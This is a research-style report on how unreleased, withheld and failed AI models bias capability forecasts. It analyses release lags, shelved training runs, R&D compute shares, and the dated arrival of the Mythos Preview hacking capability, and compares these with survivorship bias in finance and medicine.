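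New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at roughly tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12-fold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's tenfold depends on a simple model of research. But even a threefold increase in labour would be a strong reason to use a model internally as soon as possible, even if it wasn't ready for customers.

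Internal use lets a company profit from a model without releasing it, but does not by itself lengthen the lag, since the company could release the model on the same day. Buck's competition argument still applies to companies that need customers to pay for their next training run, and it applies most when several companies are close in capability. The lag could therefore shrink for most developers while growing for the leader, whose lag is the one that matters for estimating when a capability first exists.

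A new rule could also change the lag. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. This would slow internal progress but let a company keep the model private. Patel would require the developer to have the model in public use for at least 90 days of that time, which would prevent a company from building a series of private models, each with help from the last.

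Partial releases would make the lag harder to define. Mills says a company could offer products for science, mathematics or business while keeping the underlying model internal. Buck notes that companies already sell products whose users can't be sure what the model is doing. A database could list such a product on its launch date, but the model's recorded score would be too low if outside testers couldn't measure its full abilities.

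### Why the same lag can hide more capability

Buck and Patel agree that the same lag matters more when progress is faster. The gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of internal progress. The table uses ECI's older pace of 6 points a year, its recent pace of 14, and a hypothetical doubling to 28.

| Lag | Gap at 6 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
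|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 points | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 7 months | 3.5 points | 8.2 points | 16.3 points |
| 10 months | 5.0 points | 11.7 points | 23.3 points |

Three months of progress at the recent pace adds as much capability as seven months at the older pace. Competition could therefore have cut the release lag by more than half since GPT-4 without reducing the gap in capability. The faster pace also means that private models could be much further ahead than they used to be even if companies release them just as quickly, so Mills's sources need not contradict Buck.

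If a gain of 5 ECI points still corresponds to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, a model 2.5 months ahead of the best public model could complete tasks 1.5 times as long with ECI growth of 14 points a year, and 2.2 times as long with growth of 28 points a year.

Forecasters who learn a private model's score have to use the current rate of progress to convert its lead over public models into time. Someone who saw a 5-point lead and used the oldest rate, about 6 points a year, would estimate that the model was ten months ahead. If progress had since sped up to 28 points a year, the lead would be 2.1 months, and the estimate of when the capability first existed would be almost eight months too early.

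A speed-up also appears late in public data. Suppose a developer's lag is always three months and its internal pace doubles today from 14 points a year to 28. For the next three months, its releases keep improving at the old rate, while its private lead grows from 3.5 points to 7. Forecasters then need several more releases to tell a new pace from a single jump. Even with a year of data after October 2025, including models the public had never used, METR's estimates ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold.

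## Reports of failed and abandoned training runs

Companies also keep models out of public view because the models did not work. These failures matter most to forecasters who reason from money or computing power. A "failed run" can mean a run that crashed partway through or a finished model that disappointed its developer. Developers also run many small experiments that they never intended to release.

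### Runs that broke down

The fullest public record of a troubled run comes from Meta. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a language model with 175 billion parameters on 992 GPUs, and the team also released its daily logbook. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, 70 or more automatic ones. Each restart sent training back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. At other times the model's loss began to rise instead of falling. The team usually recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They also tried a simpler training algorithm partway through, but switched back when progress stalled.

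The loss of Google's PaLM spiked about 20 times during training, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), and its developers recovered by going back to a checkpoint and skipping some of the data. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. One broken GPU stopped the whole job, so the team kept four spare machines ready.

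The developers of OPT, PaLM and K2 finished their models anyway, and a database can list all three like any other model. Forecasters would learn more from a breakdown that ended a model's development, but a team with no model to present has little reason to write a paper. Even successful teams seldom publish much about their difficulties. Zhang and colleagues note that papers generally omit them, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that developers rarely release complete logbooks.

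Better engineering has reduced the time lost to crashes. In a trial run for *HLAT* (2024), a model trained on Amazon's own chips, the system was working only 77.8% of the time. With automatic recovery, that rose to 98.8% in the main run. A model that needs 90 days of actual training would take 116 days at the first rate and 91 at the second. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a similar improvement within a month, after a team began saving checkpoints more often. Engineers still have to pay plenty of attention to crashes. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) planned an August 2026 lecture with half an hour on starting a run and an hour on keeping it going.

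Some mistakes end up in the finished model. Sevilla and colleagues point out that OpenAI discovered only after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much. GPT-3 was still a success, but an error like this can inflate a model's test scores.

### Finished models that disappointed

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest case of a large model that a developer finished and then shelved. Meta planned to release it in April 2025 at its first AI developer conference, but released two smaller Llama 4 models instead. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Capital Brief, reported that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth and that staff questioned whether its gains over earlier versions justified a release. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the date had slipped to June and then to the autumn or later, though Meta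 had never publicly committed to one. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal performance. By then, its teams had stopped running tests, as Analytics India Magazine relayed.

Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text), and Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. The standard formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies parameters by tokens by six, which gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, roughly as much as Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023.

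Outsiders know about Behemoth's failure largely because Meta had announced the model in advance. Epoch AI doesn't require a model to be released before adding it to its database, so an announced failure can qualify. But outsiders never got to test Behemoth, so forecasters who relate test scores to training compute have no independent score for one of the largest runs of its time. If the model was as weak as the reports suggest, leaving it out makes extra compute look like a more dependable way to improve models than it is.

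The reports do not show how weak Behemoth was. They rest on unnamed sources, and "poor" may have meant poor for the price or compared with competitors. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, called the model an "epic fail", which doesn't show how weak it was either.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company called Orion internally, is a weaker example. Epoch AI estimates that its training probably ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released it in early 2025. OpenAI also released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, so the delay is not a sign of disappointment. The next model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more for each full generation. Small gains from a bigger run could explain the change, but so could a way of getting the same ability with less compute. In either case, GPT-4.5 does not cause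 survivorship bias, because OpenAI released it and anyone could test it.

### The experiments behind a final run

Most of a developer's research compute goes to work that never appears under a model's name. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of its released models.

The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. If the $1 billion was the full research cost, their share would be 12%.

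The cost of the final runs is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale give a cost of about $390 million, which is most of the total for all the released models.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings by two Chinese companies to match each company's reported spending to the models it released about a quarter later.

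| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that family of models lowers the estimate to 12.2%.

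The other 77–90% includes small experiments, basic research and the production of synthetic training data, as well as models that the companies never released, so it is not a failure rate. Nobody outside the companies can separate failed large runs from the rest. The figures also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI's other R&D work used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the operations.

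Zhang and colleagues estimate that side experiments, comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the cost of OPT-175B, so the final run was about half of the total. That share may be so high partly because the team largely copied GPT-3's design instead of searching for a new one.

### What the databases count

Epoch AI records the compute used to pretrain and fine-tune each model. Its preferred method counts the operations the training required. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data is therefore listed at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, even if crashes forced the developer to repeat a fifth of the work. The alternative method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and their assumed efficiency, may capture some repeated work. Neither method includes earlier failed attempts or experiments.

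Counting only final training runs does no harm for some purposes. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied how progress in computer vision depends on compute, using final-run figures for 151 models. They point out that if final runs are always the same fraction of total compute, the estimated relationship is unbiased. If the fraction varies from model to model, it adds noise to the compute figures, which makes compute look less productive than it is.

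The size of that error depends on how different the models are. If the final run's share typically varies by a factor of two and total compute by a factor of ten, the estimated effect of compute is 8% too low. Among frontier models whose total compute varies only by a factor of three, it is 28% too low, and a forecaster would expect larger budgets to bring new capabilities later than they do. Besiroglu and colleagues did not know whether larger runs need proportionally more preliminary work, which could add another bias.

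### Forecasts based on compute or money

Suppose a capability requires a training run of a certain size, and a forecaster predicts it will arrive once a developer can afford one such run. If one in four of these runs fails, a developer needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 runs for each success. The table shows how long budgets take to grow enough to cover the extra runs, using the growth rates from earlier sections for training compute (4.4-fold a year) and the cost of frontier runs (2.4-fold a year).

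| Runs that fail | Runs per success | Delay if compute is the limit | Delay if money is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 1.33 | 2.3 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.6 months | 9.5 months |
| 75% | 4.00 | 11.2 months | 19.0 months |

The failure rates in the table are invented, because developers do not publish real ones. A rate cannot be calculated from the few known failures, because nobody knows how many large runs companies have started. The table also assumes that a failed run costs as much as a successful one. If developers stop failing runs halfway through, a 25% failure rate raises the cost per success by 17% instead of 33%.

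Ignoring failures makes a forecast too confident as well as too early. If a run takes four months and one in four fails, there is a 75% chance of no delay, a 19% chance of a four-month delay and a 6% chance of eight months or more. The average delay is only 1.3 months, but a forecast that ignores failures leaves out the 25% chance of a delay of at least four months.

Competition reduces how much failed runs delay the first appearance of a capability. If three developers attempt a suitable run at the same time, each with an independent 25% chance of failure, the chance that all three fail is 1.6%. That chance would be much higher if all three had adopted the same flawed method.

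Mistaking a research budget for a training run causes a far larger error. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a forecaster who assumed all R&D compute went into one run would overestimate the run's size at least tenfold. With compute growing 4.4-fold a year, the forecast would be about 19 months too early. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* avoids this error by budgeting separately for other work, including 35% of the leading company's compute for experiments and 20% for synthetic data.

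Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of large models assumed that 30–40% of AI compute would go to training released models. That looks high next to OpenAI's 2024 figures, in which final training runs made up about 7% of all compute spending, including spending on serving users. The forecast still matched early counts, so another of its inputs may have been too low, or OpenAI may be unusual.

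### Forecasts based on dates

A trend fitted to release dates, such as those for the ECI and METR's time horizons, includes the time that developers lost to failures. Suppose a developer needs nine months to produce each new model when nothing goes wrong, each model adds 12 ECI points, and each failed run adds four months. If one run in four fails, a new model takes 10.3 months on average, and scores rise 13.9 points a year. A forecaster can measure that rate from release dates and scores, without data on failed runs.

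The forecast is wrong only if the failure rate changes. If half of the runs began to fail, each new model would take 13 months and progress would slow to 11.1 points a year. A threshold 28 points away, which would take two years to reach at the old rate, would then take 30 months. If failures stopped, reaching it would take 21 months.

The rate could rise or fall. Larger clusters have more parts that can break. At OPT's rate of restarts per GPU, a cluster of 40,000 GPUs would need a restart about every 20 minutes, so developers have to improve reliability to keep a larger run going. Automatic recovery helps, but a developer that has raised its uptime from 78% to 99% has almost no uptime left to gain, so a trend fitted to the period of improvement will be slightly too steep afterwards.

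### Failed products with dangerous abilities

A model might be too expensive to sell, or mediocre at most tasks, and still be dangerous because it crosses a capability threshold in one area. Meta's staff reportedly asked whether Behemoth was enough of an improvement to release, which is a different question from whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Omitting a shelved model that crossed such a threshold makes a forecast of when the capability first exists too late, just as omitting a successful model that a company keeps private does.

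A shelved model can also help train other models. Meta called Behemoth one of the smartest language models and designed it partly to teach others (Crouse, 2025, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*). Its abilities could therefore reach the public through smaller models even if Meta never released it.

Failures also teach developers what to avoid, and some of those lessons spread. Meta published its OPT logbook partly so that others could learn from it. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments by reading papers, hearing rumours or training on the outputs of stronger models. If a follower could skip all of them, repeating the final runs would take only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. A forecaster who assumed that followers pay the leader's full research bill would then predict open-weight versions of a dangerous model too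 late. MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs fits this idea. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's, so it is unclear how much followers save.

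## The dated record of dangerous capabilities

Hacking is the best capability for testing whether missing models have misled forecasters. AISI has tracked it since 2023, and computers can check many of the results. In 2026, Anthropic also withheld a model from the public because of its hacking skills, but published enough about it for outsiders to date each step. The record for biology contains much less evidence.

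### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026. METR tested an early version in March. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 was for trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk requests about biology and hacking. Anthropic's staff had therefore used a Mythos model for six weeks before the announcement and 15 weeks before the public could use anything similar.

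METR's March test of Claude Mythos gave a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the test could place the model near the top of the scale but could not measure how far it exceeded the scale. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

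METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May. For anyone forecasting from that chart, testing and publication added a month's delay to the six weeks that had passed before Anthropic's announcement.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single scale, a cyber version of the ECI. Most of them measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

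Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, for example, found the two at a similar level. According to Epoch AI, such comparisons hid the difference because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the benchmarks were so nearly saturated that a better model could hardly score higher. Newer, harder benchmarks separated the two models clearly.

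Secrecy explains little of the seven months. Knowing about every model in use inside Anthropic would have given six weeks' more warning, and even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is twice that. Holding a model back also makes it look less exceptional when it appears, because the trend line keeps rising in the meantime. An equally strong model announced on 24 February would have been almost eight and a half months ahead of the trend line.

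Part of the surprise probably came from using an outdated trend line. Two developers beat it in the same month, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that a public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already made a notable jump in February. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Very roughly, GPT-5.5's three months could reflect a general speed-up that the trend line didn't capture, with the remaining four months specific to Mythos Preview. The two intervals overlap, so the real split could be quite different.

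The remaining jump looks real, and one likely cause is model size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview fits the earlier trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. Anthropic also credited better methods. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance, though the company kept the details private. Insiders know about training runs and new methods as well as which models exist. Outsiders who had known about this training run and these methods in 2025 could have had far more than six weeks' warning.

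### Finding flaws

The evidence is weaker for the other half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws as well as exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing partners. If spending rose more than 3.6-fold, a better model isn't needed to explain the extra discoveries.

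Older models may have been able to find many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE says even some small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than searching a whole program for one. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

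If 2025's models could already find such flaws, the capability arrived well before Mythos Preview, and forecasters missed it because nobody had spent enough money using those models to look. Adding missing models to the database would not have helped, because the relevant models were already in it.

### Was it ahead on general ability?

Mythos Preview was slightly or substantially ahead of trend on general indices, depending on the scale. When Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had not given the model an official ECI score, but outsiders estimated about 161. Epoch AI's line through record-setting models reaches 159.6 on 7 April, so a score of 161 would put the model about five weeks ahead, well inside the band around the line. Todd had heard that 161 was slightly too high, which would put the model closer to the line.

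On Anthropic's version of the index, the model scored 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year, which put it five months ahead. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. But a reader replied that the outside estimate of 161 was converted from Anthropic's scores. The two figures are therefore not independent, and an error in the conversion could explain much of the difference.

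Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 for general use. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the old trend line, so a forecaster who counted only Anthropic's released models would have seen no real change of pace that April. Adding Mythos Preview, a restricted model, made progress appear to accelerate, but one model was far too little data to measure the acceleration. Anthropic estimated it at 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6.

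Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, including Anthropic catching up with competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute. The model's price suggested that it was about five times larger than its predecessor. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend, and later releases did. METR's assessment of Anthropic ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the wider speed-up. So the forecasters who treated Mythos Preview as an outlier were probably wrong, but they would have learned this from public models within months.

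### Four dates for one ability

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. It also says that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has strong capabilities of the same kind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, giving access to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks.

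The four meanings of arrival then give these dates for the ability to build such exploits:

| Meaning of arrival | Event | Date in 2026 | Time after 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| First existence | Anthropic's staff use an early Mythos Preview | By 24 February | – |
| First measurement | Anthropic publishes its test results | By 7 April | Up to 6 weeks |
| First public access | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 15 weeks |
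| First open-weight release | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 26 weeks |

A forecast that matched the first date exactly would miss the last by six months. The order of the dates also matters for defence. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before attackers could download a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues.

These dates are less exact than they look. The early version was weaker than the one Anthropic announced, so the ability may have appeared some weeks after 24 February. Public access came in the spring if GPT-5.5 was good enough to count. It arguably did not come even in June if safeguards count, because Fable 5 blocks the requests that would make the ability dangerous. Cyber Security News also reported that US export controls had suspended foreign access to Mythos and Fable, though this is unconfirmed.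 A database entry that lists only one release date for Fable 5 leaves out these differences.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight date is the most disputed of the four because it depends on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the Mythos threshold. Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that it did not. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matches the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

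GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity benchmark and well below it on two others. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch AI had called CyberGym essentially saturated in June, so the near-tie shows little about their relative ability. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit development, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed run of another exploit test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

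Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so these scores overstate the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Still, GLM-5.3 probably has the same kind of ability at a lower level. Anthropic also had reasons to emphasise the similarity, because it competes with Z.ai and had justified its restricted release by predicting that such models would spread. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which is compatible with either view.

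AISI's July estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag did not establish when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. The estimate came from comparing GLM-5.2, the previous version, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by July, so its lag was censored, meaning forecasters knew only that it would exceed three months. AISI also warned that it was unclear whether the spring's jumps marked a new trend.

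Other tests that summer also showed that the gap remained. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was significantly below the latest frontier models.

Forecasters should not use the general-ability lag for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which would make the open-weight date for hacking two or three months too early. The four-month figure also needs care, because Epoch AI gives it alongside a gap of 8 ECI points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. The two may differ because the lag is measured from when closed models had the open model's score, while the gap in points includes any recent jump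 by closed models that open models have yet to match.

All these lags cover only the open-weight models that testers chose. If an obscure model were better at hacking than GLM-5.3, the true lag would be shorter than the published one.

### Biological models

Specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures or generate DNA sequences, barely appear in the measures that most capability forecasts use. They cannot solve mathematics problems or fix software, so they have too few benchmark scores for the ECI and no METR time horizon. Most also use too little compute to count as large-scale.

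Epoch AI's full database covers biological models better because its staff searched for them separately. By January 2025 they had collected more than 360, of which only about 3% had any safeguards. The search filled some of the gaps, but a list of models with dates and compute doesn't show which of them could help someone make a weapon. That ability has no common scale on which to plot a trend, so adding the missing models would not by itself produce a forecast.

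The dates when developers added safeguards to general-purpose models provide some evidence of when dangerous capabilities arrived. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because, unlike with its earlier models, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fable 5's restrictions on biology followed in June 2026.

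None of these dates shows that a model crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's earlier tests were reliable, none of its models crossed it before Opus 4. Opus 4 may have crossed it, a later model may have, or none may have. Treating May 2025 as the arrival date could therefore lead a forecaster to overestimate the pace of past progress and make the next forecast too early. An unlisted specialised model that crossed the threshold earlier would cause the opposite error.

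Uncertainty about biological weapons capabilities is harder to remove than uncertainty about hacking. Testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see whether it works, but nobody can safely test the whole process of making a biological weapon, so developers rely on partial tests and expert judgement. Poor measurement may distort the dates of these capabilities more than missing language models do, though both problems apply to specialised tools.

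### How dated forecasts turned out

Several predictions can be checked against the arrival of an open-weight match for Mythos Preview. After the model's announcement, the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that attackers would have something comparable within six months, according to The Decoder, though by May it thought they would need much less time. Adding published lags to 7 April also gives simple forecasts, although the organisations that measured the lags did not present them as forecasts. Experts disagree about whether GLM-5.3 counts as a match, so the last two columns compare each date with two possible outcomes. On Epoch AI's cyber index, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by 16 October.

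| Basis | Predicted arrival | If GLM-5.3 counts (about 28 August) | If it does not (after 16 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, six months | 7 October | Almost 6 weeks too late | At least 9 days too early |
| AISI's lag for most of 2025, 6 to 10 months | 7 October to 7 February | At least 6 weeks too late, roughly | Could still be right |
| AISI's lag in July 2026, 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November | Correct | Could still be right |
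| Epoch AI's general lag, four months | 7 August | 3 weeks too early | At least 10 weeks too early |

AISI's more recent lag gave the most accurate forecast, even though AISI had warned against using it to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. That forecast was also a three-month range, which made it easier to get right. Changing the definition of a match moves the actual date by at least seven weeks, which is more than the error in most of the forecasts under the first definition.

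Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made a more precise forecast of agentic ability in February 2025. It predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and agents with simple tools and little tuning would score 54%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%, about six points below the forecast for the best agents. Models with simple tools passed 70%, at least 16 points above the forecast for such agents.

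Missing models cannot explain the second error, because public models produced the higher scores. They could explain the first if an unreleased model had already reached 87%. In that case, Apollo was right about when such a model would first exist but wrong about when the public would have access to one. It is just as possible that progress slowed as fewer solvable problems remained on the test.

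From Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index, Todd predicted a time horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes that figure, but it also includes the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6, so the result hardly tests the prediction. METR had also used an early version of Mythos Preview. Todd also predicted about six hours at an 80% success rate, which would have been a better test because METR had many more tasks of that length.

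Forecasts of harm are even harder to score. Days after the announcement, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. Lambert wrote in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little had changed more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". By 30 October Lambert still largely held the earlier view, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming.

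Neither prediction included a date or a measure of harm, so both sides can claim some support. Attackers need more than a capable model because, as Lambert points out, finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Defenders also had months to prepare. A forecaster could know exactly when every private and public model crossed a threshold and still be wrong about when serious harm would follow.

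## How other fields recovered their missing cases, and what AI reporting rules require

Forecasters can date each step of Claude Mythos Preview's arrival because Anthropic chose to publish the dates. Researchers in finance and medicine once relied on voluntary disclosure too. Fund databases dropped funds that closed, and journals printed the drug trials that companies chose to submit. Researchers in both fields eventually found many of the missing cases and measured how much including them changed the average.

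### Funds and shares that disappeared

Mutual funds that perform badly tend to close or merge into better ones, so a list of today's funds leaves out many of the worst. This raises the list's average return and can make luck look like skill. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) simulated 600 managers with no skill over four years, removing the worst 5%, 10% or 20% each year. Among the survivors, managers who had done well early tended to do well later.

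The effect comes from differences in risk. Suppose 400 risky funds gain or lose 20% each year at random, 400 steady funds gain or lose 2%, and any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, about 100 risky funds remain, all of which gained 20% in both years. Someone with only the survivors' records would find that the best funds of the first year were also the best of the second. An AI developer that attempts risky training runs and announces only the successes would look reliable for the same reason.

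Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) measured the effect of survivorship on real returns in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*. They followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. Counting only the survivors overstated the average return by roughly 0.9 percentage points a year. Over 17 years, an error of that size makes an investment look about 16% larger than it was.

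A database can also include a case but omit its outcome. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, examined the database that most academic studies of American shares use. When an exchange removed a company for bankruptcy or another bad reason, the database usually lacked the final return, the change between the last exchange price and what shareholders could get afterwards. Shumway used later prices from dealers who traded the shares off the exchange to estimate that the missing returns averaged about −30%. If 2% of the shares in a portfolio are removed this way each year, leaving out those losses overstates its annual return by about 0.6 percentage points.

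The error was large enough to create a false finding. Earlier studies had reported that small companies' shares earned more than large companies' shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Shumway and Warther (1999) estimated the missing returns there at about −55% and, after including them, found no evidence that small companies' shares had ever earned more. Meta's shelved Llama 4 Behemoth leaves the same kind of gap in AI data because it has no independent test scores.

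Commercial hedge fund databases have a different problem because funds join them voluntarily. A manager can run a new fund privately for a year and then add it, with its past returns, only if it did well. In *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds*, Fung and Hsieh (2000) estimated the effect by dropping the first 12 months of each fund's record, about the usual delay before joining. This lowered the average return by 1.4 percentage points a year. They estimated the separate error from leaving out dead funds at about 3 percentage points a year.

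The known lags of GPT-4 and o1 have a similar weakness. Outsiders learned how long OpenAI had kept those models private only after the models had succeeded. Nobody has published such a history for a model that failed.

Fung and Hsieh also suggested avoiding both errors by using the records of funds that invest in hedge funds. A loss on a hedge fund that later closes stays in its investors' accounts, whether or not any database ever listed the fund. The closest AI equivalent is the accounts of whoever pays for or supplies the computing power, since a cloud company bills its customer for failed runs too. The stock-market filings that Denain and Wu used are records of this kind, but they give total spending without separating individual runs.

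### Antidepressant trials, published and unpublished

The best-known comparison in medicine is *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* by Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials it plans to use as evidence and how it will judge success, and later submit the results. Turner and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in medical journals.

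| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full set did, with a range from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

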